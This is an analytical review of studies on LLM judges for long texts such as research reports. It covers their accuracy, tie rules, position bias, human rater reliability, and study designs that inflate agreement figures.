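*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes a judge as a function with four inputs: the format (one text or several), the criteria, the text itself and, optionally, a reference. A holistic judge does without detailed criteria and usually without the reference. The prompt that Chen and colleagues use for research reports has these parts:

1. A role: the model is a strict and objective expert in evaluating research articles.
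2. The original task, so that the judge knows what the report should answer.
3. The full report, between markers that show where it begins and ends.
4. A request for an overall quality score from 0 to 10, in a fixed format and with no other text.

The judge replies in JSON, a notation for labelled data that programs can read. The reply contains one label, "overall_score", and a number, which a program copies into the results. In a pairwise version, the prompt contains two reports and the judge names the better one. Some researchers also ask the judge to explain its reasoning before it gives the score.

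This last step can fail. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), which includes a test of LLM judges on code comments, describes replies that the program can't read and replies that are valid but empty JSON. The empty replies are harder to notice. In Chen and colleagues' tests on long reports, some prompts were too long for the judge to read at once, and some judges refused to grade reports about criminal law.

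When a judge gives no usable answer, Chen and colleagues count it as a wrong verdict, so a low accuracy can mean that many answers were missing or unusable. Nagl and colleagues retry and leave the text out if the judge still fails, so one of their judges has scores for only 28 of 30 solutions.

### The early result on chat answers

Much of the confidence in LLM judges comes from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks.

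The good result on MT-Bench was for short answers, which average 194 tokens by Chen and colleagues' count. The averages in six other judge benchmarks are between 94 and 446. A serious fault takes up a good share of an answer that short. The MT-Bench result provides no evidence about whether a judge reading a 9,000-token report would notice that the conclusion contradicts a table many pages earlier, or that one of six requested topics is missing.

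### LongJudgeBench

Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench to test LLM judges on long texts. It contains 1,944 judging tasks from six datasets, with texts averaging about 9,250 tokens. They tested seven models, one of them both with and without its reasoning mode, for a total of eight judges. None was a Claude or Gemini model, and the newest from OpenAI was GPT-5.2, so the results may understate what current models can do.

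Each judge worked in four settings: with no added material, with a rubric, with a reference (such as an expert's report or the correct answer), and with both. The table shows the eight judges' average accuracy, calculated from the published scores.

| Dataset and task | Average tokens | Plain | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench: score research reports | 18,013 | 0.548 | 0.708 | 0.627 | 0.703 |
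| RealDeepResearch: score research reports | 10,131 | 0.418 | 0.479 | 0.421 | 0.466 |
| SurGE: rank scientific surveys by structure | 28,758 | 0.545 | 0.618 | 0.609 | 0.487 |
| SurGE: rank the same surveys by content | 28,758 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.543 | 0.534 |
| MA: choose the medical review with more insight | 4,764 | 0.516 | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.498 |
| VerifyBench: decide whether a final answer is correct | 3,053 | 0.549 | 0.547 | 0.817 | 0.784 |
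| WritingPreferenceBench: choose the better creative text | 3,509 | 0.577 | 0.578 | – | – |

Of the 32 combinations of judge and setting, Qwen3-Max with a reference had the highest average accuracy, 0.674. The mean over all combinations was 0.564, and only 12 exceeded 0.60.

Rubrics helped most on DeepResearch Bench, where all eight judges improved. Experts had scored these reports for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, and the final score was a weighted sum of the four. The rubric probably helped because it lists the qualities the experts counted. But on survey content and medical insight, all eight judges got worse with a rubric. Chen and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that the rubric drew attention to things that are easy to spot, such as whether a topic appears, when the experts cared about accuracy and depth.

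Chen and colleagues conclude that references help more than rubrics, but this depends heavily on VerifyBench, where a judge without the reference has to solve the problem itself, while a judge with the reference only has to compare two answers. Without VerifyBench and the creative texts, rubrics did slightly better than references on the remaining open-ended reports, surveys and reviews. The averages for these were 0.522 for plain judging, 0.555 with a rubric, 0.541 with a reference and 0.537 with both.

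References may still matter more for other kinds of writing. In *RAVEL* (2026), a benchmark for text synthesis, a high-quality reference improved the judge's agreement with expert ratings more than any other part of the set-up did.

Newer or more expensive judges weren't necessarily better. GPT-5.2 averaged between 0.45 and 0.53 across the four settings. The much smaller Qwen3-32B averaged between 0.55 and 0.61 without reasoning, and turning on its reasoning mode lowered its overall average from 0.576 to 0.525. The top judge also depends on the measure used. By Spearman correlation, the best combination was Qwen3-32B without reasoning and with a rubric (0.565), ahead of Qwen3-Max with a reference (0.549).

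### Why 0.5 is not the chance level

Chen and colleagues' strict rule for ties can push the chance level below 0.5, so they are too harsh in describing the mean of 0.564 as only slightly above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Tied scores can greatly lower a judge's accuracy on RealDeepResearch, which has 16 reports for each question and therefore 120 pairs. Suppose a judge gives six reports a 7, five an 8 and five a 9. Then 35 of the 120 pairs are tied, and if the human scores contain no ties, the judge gets all 35 wrong. If it assigned these scores at random, it would order about half of the other 85 pairs correctly, for an expected accuracy of about 0.35.

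The plain judges' 0.418 on this dataset is therefore not evidence that they did worse than chance. All eight had weak but positive Kendall correlations with the human scores, between 0.14 and 0.29, so they probably ordered more pairs correctly than incorrectly.

Ties have a similar effect on newer judges. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and LLM judges compared research ideas, which are much shorter than reports. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave exactly the same verdict as a person about 64% and 65% of the time, respectively, and preferred the opposite idea in only 10% and 7% of cases. In the remaining quarter or so, either the person or the model chose a tie while the other had a preference, which is a much less serious disagreement.

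### Position and length

To measure position bias, Chen and colleagues showed the judge each pair of texts in both orders and counted how often it picked the same position both times. Judges did so for 10.6% to 78.7% of the pairs of creative texts and 21.1% to 55.6% of the pairs of medical reviews. GPT-5.2 was the most affected on the medical reviews.

A judge that picks the same position twice is right once and wrong once, so it gets half a mark for the pair. It is possible to subtract these half marks and estimate how often the judge was right when its verdict survived the swap. If p is the share of pairs decided by position, and the judge never declares a tie, then

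accuracy on stable pairs = (accuracy − p/2) / (1 − p)

For the creative texts, this gives:

| Judge | Decided by position | Accuracy | Accuracy on stable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 0.559 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 16.0% | 0.616 | 0.64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 0.591 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 21.3% | 0.639 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 0.588 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 0.527 | 0.55 |
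| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 0.584 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 0.511 | 0.55 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose according to the order of the texts on most pairs but did best on the rest. Those remaining pairs were probably easier, so the 0.72 somewhat overstates its performance. Still, anyone using this judge could run both orders and treat conflicting verdicts as a tie. The same precaution would do little for Kimi-K2.6, whose verdicts rarely changed with the order and were right only slightly more often than chance.

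Position bias seems less extreme in many other models. *Ideation Arena* (2026) tested 11 judges by swapping the order of the research proposals they compared. GPT-4o gave the same overall verdict in both orders only 45.0% of the time, while the other ten did so 70.6% to 92.5% of the time.

How judges' accuracy changed with text length depended on the dataset. Chen and colleagues sorted the texts in each dataset by length, divided them into quarters and calculated the accuracy of four of the stronger judges in the plain setting. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. It peaked in the second quarter on DeepResearch Bench and showed no clear pattern on the medical reviews. Some judges did better on the longer creative texts.

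Length is also hard to separate from other differences between the texts. In SurGE, one simple system's surveys averaged 2,156 tokens and another's averaged 47,028, so the length of a pair depends largely on which systems wrote it.

### Other tests on research reports

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published agreement with human judgment on deep research reports. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, its evaluator gave the same verdict as people on 69 of 80 pairs (86%), under the same strict rule for ties. Cohen's kappa was 0.75.

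This evaluator scores each report on criteria that people reviewed in advance, compares matching passages from the two reports and looks up important claims in outside sources. The researchers also deliberately included some pairs of reports with large gaps between their machine scores, and such pairs are probably easier to judge. The result shows that close agreement on long reports is possible, but a plain prompt to the same model, without these steps, may do worse.

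Two smaller tests of LLM judges on reports gave mixed results. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared ten pairs of research reports written by AI systems, and five experts judged each pair. GPT-5.5 matched 68% of the individual expert verdicts, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Because there were only ten pairs, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's figure is wide, from 54% to 80%.

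*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) tested three judges on investment reports about eight companies. On the reports from OpenAI's system, GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 75% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 45% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 30%. The researchers then used GPT-5 for the rest of their work. Its 75% may be too high, since picking the best of several judges in a small test favours one that scored well by chance.

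Newer models can also disagree with experts in specialist fields. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared how LLM judges and medical specialists ranked AI tools on their answers to doctors' questions. These answers were probably shorter than reports. The average Kendall correlation with the specialists' rankings was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on which tool was best but disagreed on how to rank the others.

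### Human-written and model-written texts

Most of these benchmarks contain mainly model-written texts. If a judge treats human writing differently, its scores can't show whether a model writes better reports than people do.

For *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers compared drafts of literature reviews in their own fields, and Qwen3-235B, now an old model, judged 500 of the same comparisons. The researchers ranked the human drafts first among ten sources, while the model ranked them eighth.

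Zhao and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.47 between the judge's and the experts' rankings and conclude that plain LLM judges are badly misaligned with experts. In their published ratings, however, the two rankings of the nine AI systems correlate at 0.97, and no system's position differs by more than one place. The judge seems to have been good at identifying which AI system wrote better reviews, but very bad at assessing whether any of them matched a person.

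The judge was also much less reliable on single comparisons. On overall usefulness, it matched the experts 61% of the time, while experts matched each other 86% of the time. Ties lower the judge's figure somewhat, because whatever the judge answers, it gets only half credit when the expert saw no difference. On the quality of research suggestions, the judge matched the experts more often (62%) than they matched each other (56%).

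BenGER, the set of German law exams, allows a closer comparison because its blind reviewers graded both kinds of text. The solutions by models average between about 700 and 2,400 words, depending on the model. Nagl and colleagues' main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, isn't holistic either, since it has a rubric and a reference solution. Its correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers applies to the 30 solutions that people wrote, half of them with AI help. On the 15 model-written solutions, agreement was lower on every measure:

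| GPT-5.4-mini against the reviewers' average | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Average error (out of 100 points) | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Cohen's kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Nagl and colleagues also tested whether a judge could replace a reviewer. They left out one reviewer at a time and checked whether the judge was about as close to the remaining reviewers as the omitted reviewer was, with a small allowance for the judge's lower cost. A judge passed if it met this standard for at least half of the five reviewers. Two of the six judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Opus 4.7, passed the test on the human-written solutions, but none passed it on the model-written ones.

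These differences could easily be due to chance. With 15 solutions, a correlation of 0.64 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The replacement test uses even less data, since each reviewer graded only 7 to 11 of the model-written solutions.

The evidence is stronger that some judges are too generous to model-written solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the human-written solutions 6.8 points above the reviewers' average and the model-written ones 18.2 points above it. For Qwen3.5-397B, the figures were 8.7 and 16.7. Either judge would make models look considerably better compared with law students than the reviewers' scores do. GPT-5.4-mini was within half a point of the reviewers' average for both kinds of solution.

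It is unclear how well these results carry over to other legal writing. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave models an exam in which candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber write a judgment, and found that automatic grades differed substantially from the examiners'. The models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, are now old. The examiners noted that the best answers looked like real court documents at first glance, although none of them passed.

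### Finding the bad texts

If most texts are good, a judge can agree with people nearly all the time and still miss most of the bad ones, so high overall agreement can hide a failure that matters a lot in practice.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well GPT-4 identifies poor summaries, using short summaries of news articles. People who had built summarisation systems rated each summary from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or below counted as poor. In the table, recall is the share of poor summaries that GPT-4 flagged, and precision is the share of flagged summaries that the raters also considered poor.

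| Quality | Summaries rated poor | GPT-4 precision | GPT-4 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 79% | 48% |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 44% | 69% |
| Consistency with the article | 9.6% | 65% | 71% |
| Fluency | 7.1% | 52% | 43% |

Out of 1,000 summaries, 71 would have poor fluency. GPT-4 would flag about 59 summaries, but only 31 of those would be poor, and it would miss the other 40 poor ones.

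Combining judges helped a little. When Li and colleagues averaged the scores of GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3 70B, F1 for the poor summaries was two or three points higher than with the best single model. Three weaker models together often did worse than the best of the three. A panel also doesn't protect against errors that its members share. In the clinical study, the judgments of an ensemble had a correlation of −0.07 with those of the specialists.

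The judges in this experiment are too old, and the summaries too short, to predict error rates on current research reports. The problem with the measure still applies, and arguably matters more as models improve and bad reports get rarer. Pairwise accuracy doesn't solve this problem, because it gives a choice between two excellent reports the same weight as a choice between a sound report and a dangerous one.

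### Consistent judges that disagree with people

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that stable scores across repeated runs, which researchers sometimes take as a sign of quality, don't guarantee that a judge agrees with humans. Two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 short answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%, but their correlations with human scores were only 0.28 and 0.34. LLaMA-3-8B also scored the answers 23 points too high on average.

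Disagreement among the raters can't explain this, because the nine people who scored the answers had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other. But by current standards, both judges are very weak, and the version of GPT-2 that wrote the answers is tiny. The experiment shows that a judge can be consistent and wrong, but not how common this is among good judges.

In BenGER, Nagl and colleagues ran a better judge, GPT-5.4-mini, three more times on the model-written solutions. Its scores for a typical solution had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. They differed from the reviewers' scores by 13.1 points on average, so most of the disagreement did not come from random variation between runs. Averaging the three runs didn't consistently bring the scores closer to the reviewers'.

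Agreement between different LLM judges is also weak evidence that they agree with experts. In LitReview Arena, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with each other on overall usefulness 75% of the time, while Qwen agreed with the experts 61% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher agreement between the models to shared preferences, such as a preference for polished prose.

### What a disagreement can mean

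When a judge and an expert disagree, a benchmark records an error by the judge but not its cause. On survey content, for example, GPT-5.2's ranking correlated negatively with the experts' in all four of LongJudgeBench's settings, and the correlation was lowest, at −0.40, when the judge had both a rubric and a reference. The scores are consistent with at least three explanations: GPT-5.2 may have preferred shorter surveys, lost track of four long documents in one prompt, or had a different idea of good content.

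Chen and colleagues read individual cases to look for causes of these disagreements. The chemistry answer that Qwen3-Max scored 9.26 and people scored 5.87 mostly explained how to use the software, although the user wanted to know how to simulate an electric field when the orientation of the molecules was uncertain. In another case, a user asked about Streamable HTTP, a method of sending data, and received about 14,000 tokens that mainly covered a different kind of streaming. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and scored the answer 8.85, while people scored it 5.37.

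These explanations are plausible, but two chosen examples can't show how often each kind of mistake happens. Some of the gap may also come from Qwen3-Max scoring leniently in general. If it gave most reports around 9, we could infer little about this answer in particular from its 9.26.

The human label can be wrong too. On DeepResearch Bench, the experts' agreement with each other was only 68%, and LongJudgeBench uses their average score as the correct answer. On the medical reviews, eight graduate students chose among five options, from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. The researchers turned the votes into numbers and recorded a tie only if the average was exactly in the middle. If seven students saw no difference and one slightly preferred B, the label would be B, and a judge that called the pair a tie would be marked wrong even though it agreed with seven of the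 students.

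## Studies of the human raters themselves

Benchmarks for LLM judges treat the human score as the correct answer, but that score also contains some error. It would often change if the same expert graded the report on another day, or if a colleague graded it instead. This variation lowers every judge's measured agreement with the human scores, even for a judge that applies the experts' standard exactly.

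### How rater noise limits a correlation

The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the texts, as opposed to random error. It runs from 0 to 1. If two equally careful experts grade the same texts independently, the correlation between their scores is an estimate of the reliability of one expert's scores. When both human and judge scores contain random error, the correlation between them shrinks:

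observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of human scores × reliability of judge scores)

Suppose the human scores have a reliability of 0.55 and the judge's scores have a reliability of 0.90. The square root of 0.55 × 0.90 is about 0.70, so even a judge with a true correlation of 1 would have an observed correlation of only about 0.70. An observed correlation of 0.60 would mean a true correlation of about 0.85.

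Averaging several raters reduces the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters, where R is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With three raters and R = 0.55, this is 1.65 / 2.10, or about 0.79. The highest possible correlation rises from 0.70 to 0.84, and the same judge that scored 0.60 against single raters would score about 0.72. A correlation with one rater per text is therefore not directly comparable to a correlation with the average of three.

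A reliability of 0.55 is realistic for a single rater. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated models' interpretations of remarks from qualitative research for accuracy, nuance and coherence. A single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55, while the averaged scores reached an acceptable level. By contrast, the average score from the nine people who rated short answers for Tiwari had a reliability of 0.996.

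Both formulas assume that raters' errors are independent. If all the raters overrate confident prose, that bias counts as real variation, and adding more raters makes the biased score more reliable.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes an extreme case of raters agreeing without being accurate. It comes from A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to random visitors and measures which works better. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience predicted the results of 50 tests. They agreed with each other fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.53, but even their high-confidence predictions were right only 49.3% of the time. A single practitioner's predictions had a reliability of 0.54, so by the Spearman–Brown formula the average of all fifteen would reach about 0.95, even though their shared opinion had no relation to the results. Web pages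 are very different from research reports, but reports rarely come with an outcome that could reveal such an error.

Repeating a human evaluation can reverse its result. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, examined three evaluations of short texts, each of which two other teams had repeated. In one, people ranked three systems' explanations of fact-checks. The original scores correlated at 1.00 with one repetition and −0.54 with the other. In all three cases, groups of LLM judges, all now old models, strongly agreed with one repetition and not with the other. Huidrom and Belz suggest using LLM judges to identify which human result is the outlier. That seems reasonable as a hint, but a correlation based on three systems is very unstable, and the judges might agree with one group of people because they share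 its biases.

### The ScholarQA-CS2 study

The most detailed study of people who rate deep research reports is by Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI. They examined ScholarQA-CS2, the institute's benchmark of computer science questions from real users. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report on answer recall (the share of required points that the report covers), answer relevance (the share of paragraphs that address the question), citation precision and citation recall. The overall score is the average of these four.

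Five experts, four of them with PhDs, compared reports in sets of three. There were three settings:

- Overall preference: the experts received random questions and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals according to their own preference, with ties allowed. Two experts ranked each set, which took 45 to 50 minutes. This produced 600 pairs of reports from 200 questions.
- Near-experts: four of the experts each chose five questions in or near their own field. Before ranking the reports, they rated them on the judge's four dimensions, so each set took about 90 minutes. This produced 60 pairs.
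- Deep experts: all five experts wrote five questions each on topics they knew intimately, then rated and ranked the reports in the same way. This produced 75 pairs.

In the overall preference setting, two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, and the judge matched the experts on 51.6%. When the experts agreed, the judge matched them 62.4% of the time.

These figures are better than they look, because ties push the chance level below 50%. Hwang and colleagues set the judge's tie threshold so that the judge produced about as many ties as the experts. An agreement of 51.6% could therefore be well above chance.

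The experts also contradicted each other less often than the 55.0% suggests. They picked opposite winners on about 17% of pairs, if the relaxed tie rule behind the 82.9% figure gives full credit whenever only one expert called a tie.

On the pairs where the experts agreed, the judge's tau-b rose from 0.40 to 0.60 for systems and from 0.25 to 0.36 for individual reports. In the final rankings, the judge and the experts put 11 of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order. Three of the four reversals involved Elicit, which the judge ranked second and the experts fifth. Hwang and colleagues had converted all reports to one format to hide their origin, and suspect this made Elicit's reports harder to read. If so, the reformatting caused part of the disagreement.

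### Rating the same dimension as the judge

An expert's overall preference is a poor test of any one of the judge's four scores. For example, an expert may prefer the report with better citations even though it covers fewer points, which makes the judge's answer recall score look wrong even if it is accurate. The table shows how often the judge's scores matched the experts' overall preferences and how often they matched the experts' ratings of the same dimension.

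| Judge's score | Near-experts: preference | Near-experts: same dimension | Deep experts: preference | Deep experts: same dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

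Answer recall improved the most. Its tau-b also rose, from 0.00 to 0.49 for near-experts and from 0.09 to 0.21 for deep experts, so a change in the number of ties can't explain the whole gain. Someone might have discarded a usable measure after seeing only the preference figures.

Citation precision barely changed, possibly because the experts and the judge checked different claims. The experts picked five to eight that they considered central, while the judge selected its own. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also checked. Their verdicts matched the judge's 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim and 75% of the time on whether a particular citation supported it. When they disagreed about full support, the judge's verdict was the more lenient one 85% of the time, so its citation recall scores are probably somewhat too high.

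### Near-experts and deep experts

The judge's overall score matched the preferences of near-experts 65.0% of the time (tau-b 0.50) and those of deep experts 57.3% of the time (tau-b 0.25). Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but can't yet reproduce a specialist's assessment. This is plausible because a specialist is more likely to notice that an important paper is missing.

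The evidence for it is weak, however. With only 60 and 75 pairs, the gap of about eight points is no larger than its standard error, and the true uncertainty is greater because each question supplied three pairs. The two settings also used different questions, and the deep-expert setting used another system in place of Elicit. On answer relevance, the judge agreed more with the deep experts.

The experts then reviewed 151 cases where they had disagreed with the judge about the relevance of a passage. They saw the judge's reasoning when it was available, and could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and deep experts both kept their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the judge's verdict more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

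The experts also disagreed about what makes a report good. One expert's preferences mostly followed that expert's own ratings of relevance and recall, while another gave much more weight to citation recall. Hwang and colleagues argue that such disagreement is often not random noise. If so, the attenuation formula is somewhat misleading, because it treats all differences between raters as error. An average over many experts would reliably measure a compromise between their preferences, but it might not help a particular reader choose a report.

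### How the choice of systems changes agreement

Hwang and colleagues recalculated both kinds of agreement for different subsets of their systems:

| Systems compared | Expert with expert | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| All except Elicit | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| One good, one middling, one poor | 64.1% | 71.4% |
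| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The judge's agreement with the experts ranges from 43% to 84% depending on which systems are compared, even though the judge, the experts and the grading procedure stay the same. The choice of systems also determines whether the judge agrees with the experts more or less than they agree with each other. A developer could get a high figure by including one weak system in the test. The figure for the best systems is usually more relevant, since most people can rule out the worst one without help.

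The choice of judge mattered much less. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 gave overall agreement between 51.5% and 57.1%. All of these models are old, so current ones may do better.

### Validation designs that can inflate agreement

In the main part of the ScholarQA-CS2 study, the experts gave their verdicts independently of the judge. Some other studies give the judge an advantage by showing people its output or by adjusting the judge to their scores.

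#### Asking whether a score is reasonable

In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) present DualGraph, a system that writes deep research reports. To check the LLM judge they used to evaluate it, they showed five people with research experience the judge's scores and reasoning for ten reports, covering 254 criteria. The reviewers marked the judge's work on each criterion "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They marked 97.5% reasonable, and all five approved the judge's work on 88.6% of the criteria.

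This test is much easier to pass than independent grading. A reviewer who would have given a report 6 out of 10 may well find an 8 reasonable, especially after reading a fluent argument for it. The experts in the ScholarQA-CS2 study rarely insisted on their own verdicts after a disagreement, so they might also have shown high approval if asked a similar question, even though independent agreement was close to 50%.

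Shi and colleagues also report high agreement among the reviewers, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.95, but this measure stays high when nearly all labels are the same. The published counts imply only 32 objections, spread over 29 criteria, and on at least 26 of those criteria only one of the five reviewers objected. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, would be below 0.1. The reviewers agreed that most scores were acceptable but rarely agreed on which were not. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the judge's scores match those that people would give.

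#### Tuning the prompt on the test reports

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepResearch-ReportEval, which uses GPT-4o as its judge. Three experts scored 120 reports by Qwen's research system, whose reports average about 5,500 tokens. The researchers then rewrote the judge's prompts repeatedly until its scores were close to the experts' average, and measured agreement on the same 120 reports.

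Some of a prompt's agreement with the three experts will come from fitting their random errors and the peculiarities of those reports. That part would disappear on new reports. The usual remedy is to tune the prompt on some reports and test it on others.

Even after tuning, the judge's quality scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When Fan and colleagues later used the judge to compare four commercial systems, the best and worst were only 0.61 points apart on overall quality. Averaging over 100 reports removes much of the random error, but not any bias towards a particular system's style.

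They also ran a somewhat more independent test, with new reports on the questions used for tuning. Different models wrote three reports for each of the 120 questions, and the judge's rankings matched the experts' in 61.11% of cases. The cases are probably positions in the rankings or pairs of reports, since there are 360 of either and 220 out of 360 is 61.11%, while 61.11% of 120 is not a whole number. Guessing would get about 33% of positions or 50% of pairs right.

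#### Letting people correct a model's scores

The team behind LongJudgeBench also runs AEOLLM-2, a competition for automatic graders of deep research reports. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's 640 reports, which have a median length of about 9,600 tokens. The team kept half of the reports hidden for the final test, which avoids the tuning problem.

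The human scores for comprehensiveness, insight and instruction following started as drafts by a language model, which also retrieved the evidence. People then revised the drafts where they thought it necessary. This saves a lot of work, but reviewers may accept a score they would not have given themselves, which would raise the measured agreement of any judge that resembles the drafting model. Suppose a judge would match 60% of people's independent verdicts and 80% of the drafting model's. If reviewers accept half the drafts without much thought and grade the rest independently, the judge's measured agreement rises from 60% to 70%.

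Readability can serve as a comparison because two people scored it without a draft, and a third joined if their scores differed substantially. The table shows Spearman correlations with the final human scores.

| | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Instruction following | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the human score | Revised draft | Revised draft | Revised draft | People only |
| Best team on that dimension | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
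| GLM-4.7 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Agreement was lower on readability than on comprehensiveness and insight, as would be expected if the drafts inflated agreement on those two. But agreement on instruction following was about as low as on readability, even though those scores did start as drafts. Some dimensions may be harder to judge, as Chen and colleagues suggest, so the results don't show how much the drafts mattered. Rater noise alone doesn't explain the low readability figures either, because the averaged readability scores had a reliability of 0.76, which would allow a correlation of up to 0.87.

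Drafts can also improve human labels. The DeepFact experts became much more accurate after considering an AI checker's arguments. A sensible compromise would be to have people score a random sample without seeing the drafts, and to report agreement on that sample separately.

### What studies leave out

Readers can notice such problems only if researchers describe how they collected the human scores. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. All the papers used people to evaluate free-form text, but mostly dialogue, summaries and other texts shorter than a research report. They looked for 20 details that help others interpret or repeat a study, and expected most papers to report about 15 or 16 of them, but the median paper reported seven.

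| Detail | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that people rated | 98% |
| Number of texts rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions for raters | about 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Steps for resolving disagreements | about 30% |
| Statistical measures, such as confidence intervals | 9% |
| Calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

These figures are generous, because Mei and colleagues counted a detail as reported even if the information about it was incomplete. Among papers that gave the number of raters, the median was three. Some papers used their own authors as raters.

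If a paper doesn't report how well its raters agreed, a reader can't estimate how much noise in the human scores lowered a judge's correlation with them. A correlation of 0.5 might be close to the maximum possible or far below it. Mei and colleagues found no obvious improvement in reporting among papers that used human scores to test LLM judges, where these details matter most.

After several weeks of training, three of the review's own coders agreed with the lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions about five papers, with a kappa of only 0.51. Deciding whether a paper reports a detail is much simpler than judging whether a long analysis is good.

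### When a judge agrees with experts more than they agree with each other

Several studies have found that an LLM judge agrees with experts more closely than the experts agree with each other. It is tempting to conclude that the judge is better than an expert. If errors are independent, there is some truth in this. Let R be the reliability of one expert's scores and c the judge's correlation with the view that the experts share. Then

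correlation between two experts = R

correlation between the judge and one expert = c × √R

The judge's figure is higher whenever c is greater than √R, which is a typical expert's correlation with the shared view. So the judge is better than a typical expert at predicting the panel's shared view, but it may not be better at recognising a good report.

A judge's correlation with the average of several raters should also be compared with a single rater's correlation with the average of the others. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the average correlation between two of the 16 experts was only 0.158, partly because nearly all scores were close to the maximum. The judge's correlation with the average of all 16 was substantially higher, but that could just reflect the averaging, since an average is much less noisy than one person's scores.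 By the formulas above, a typical expert would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, and the judge needs to exceed that figure.

Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) avoid this problem in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*. Both work for Redpine, which makes the literature search tool they tested. Claude Opus 5 answered 179 biomedical questions with and without the tool, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer stated, contradicted or did not address two to four required claims. According to Sonnet, answers written with the tool stated 80.1% of the claims, compared with 70.2% for ordinary web search.

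To check the judge, three experts with PhD-level training labelled the answers to 22 of the questions. The average kappa was 0.59 between the judge and an expert, and 0.48 between two experts. When a majority of the experts agreed on a claim's label, the judge matched it 90% of the time. The judge also passed a replacement test similar to the one in BenGER. Dorm and Vesterbacka point out that this test gets easier to pass as the experts disagree more, and describe the result as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it".

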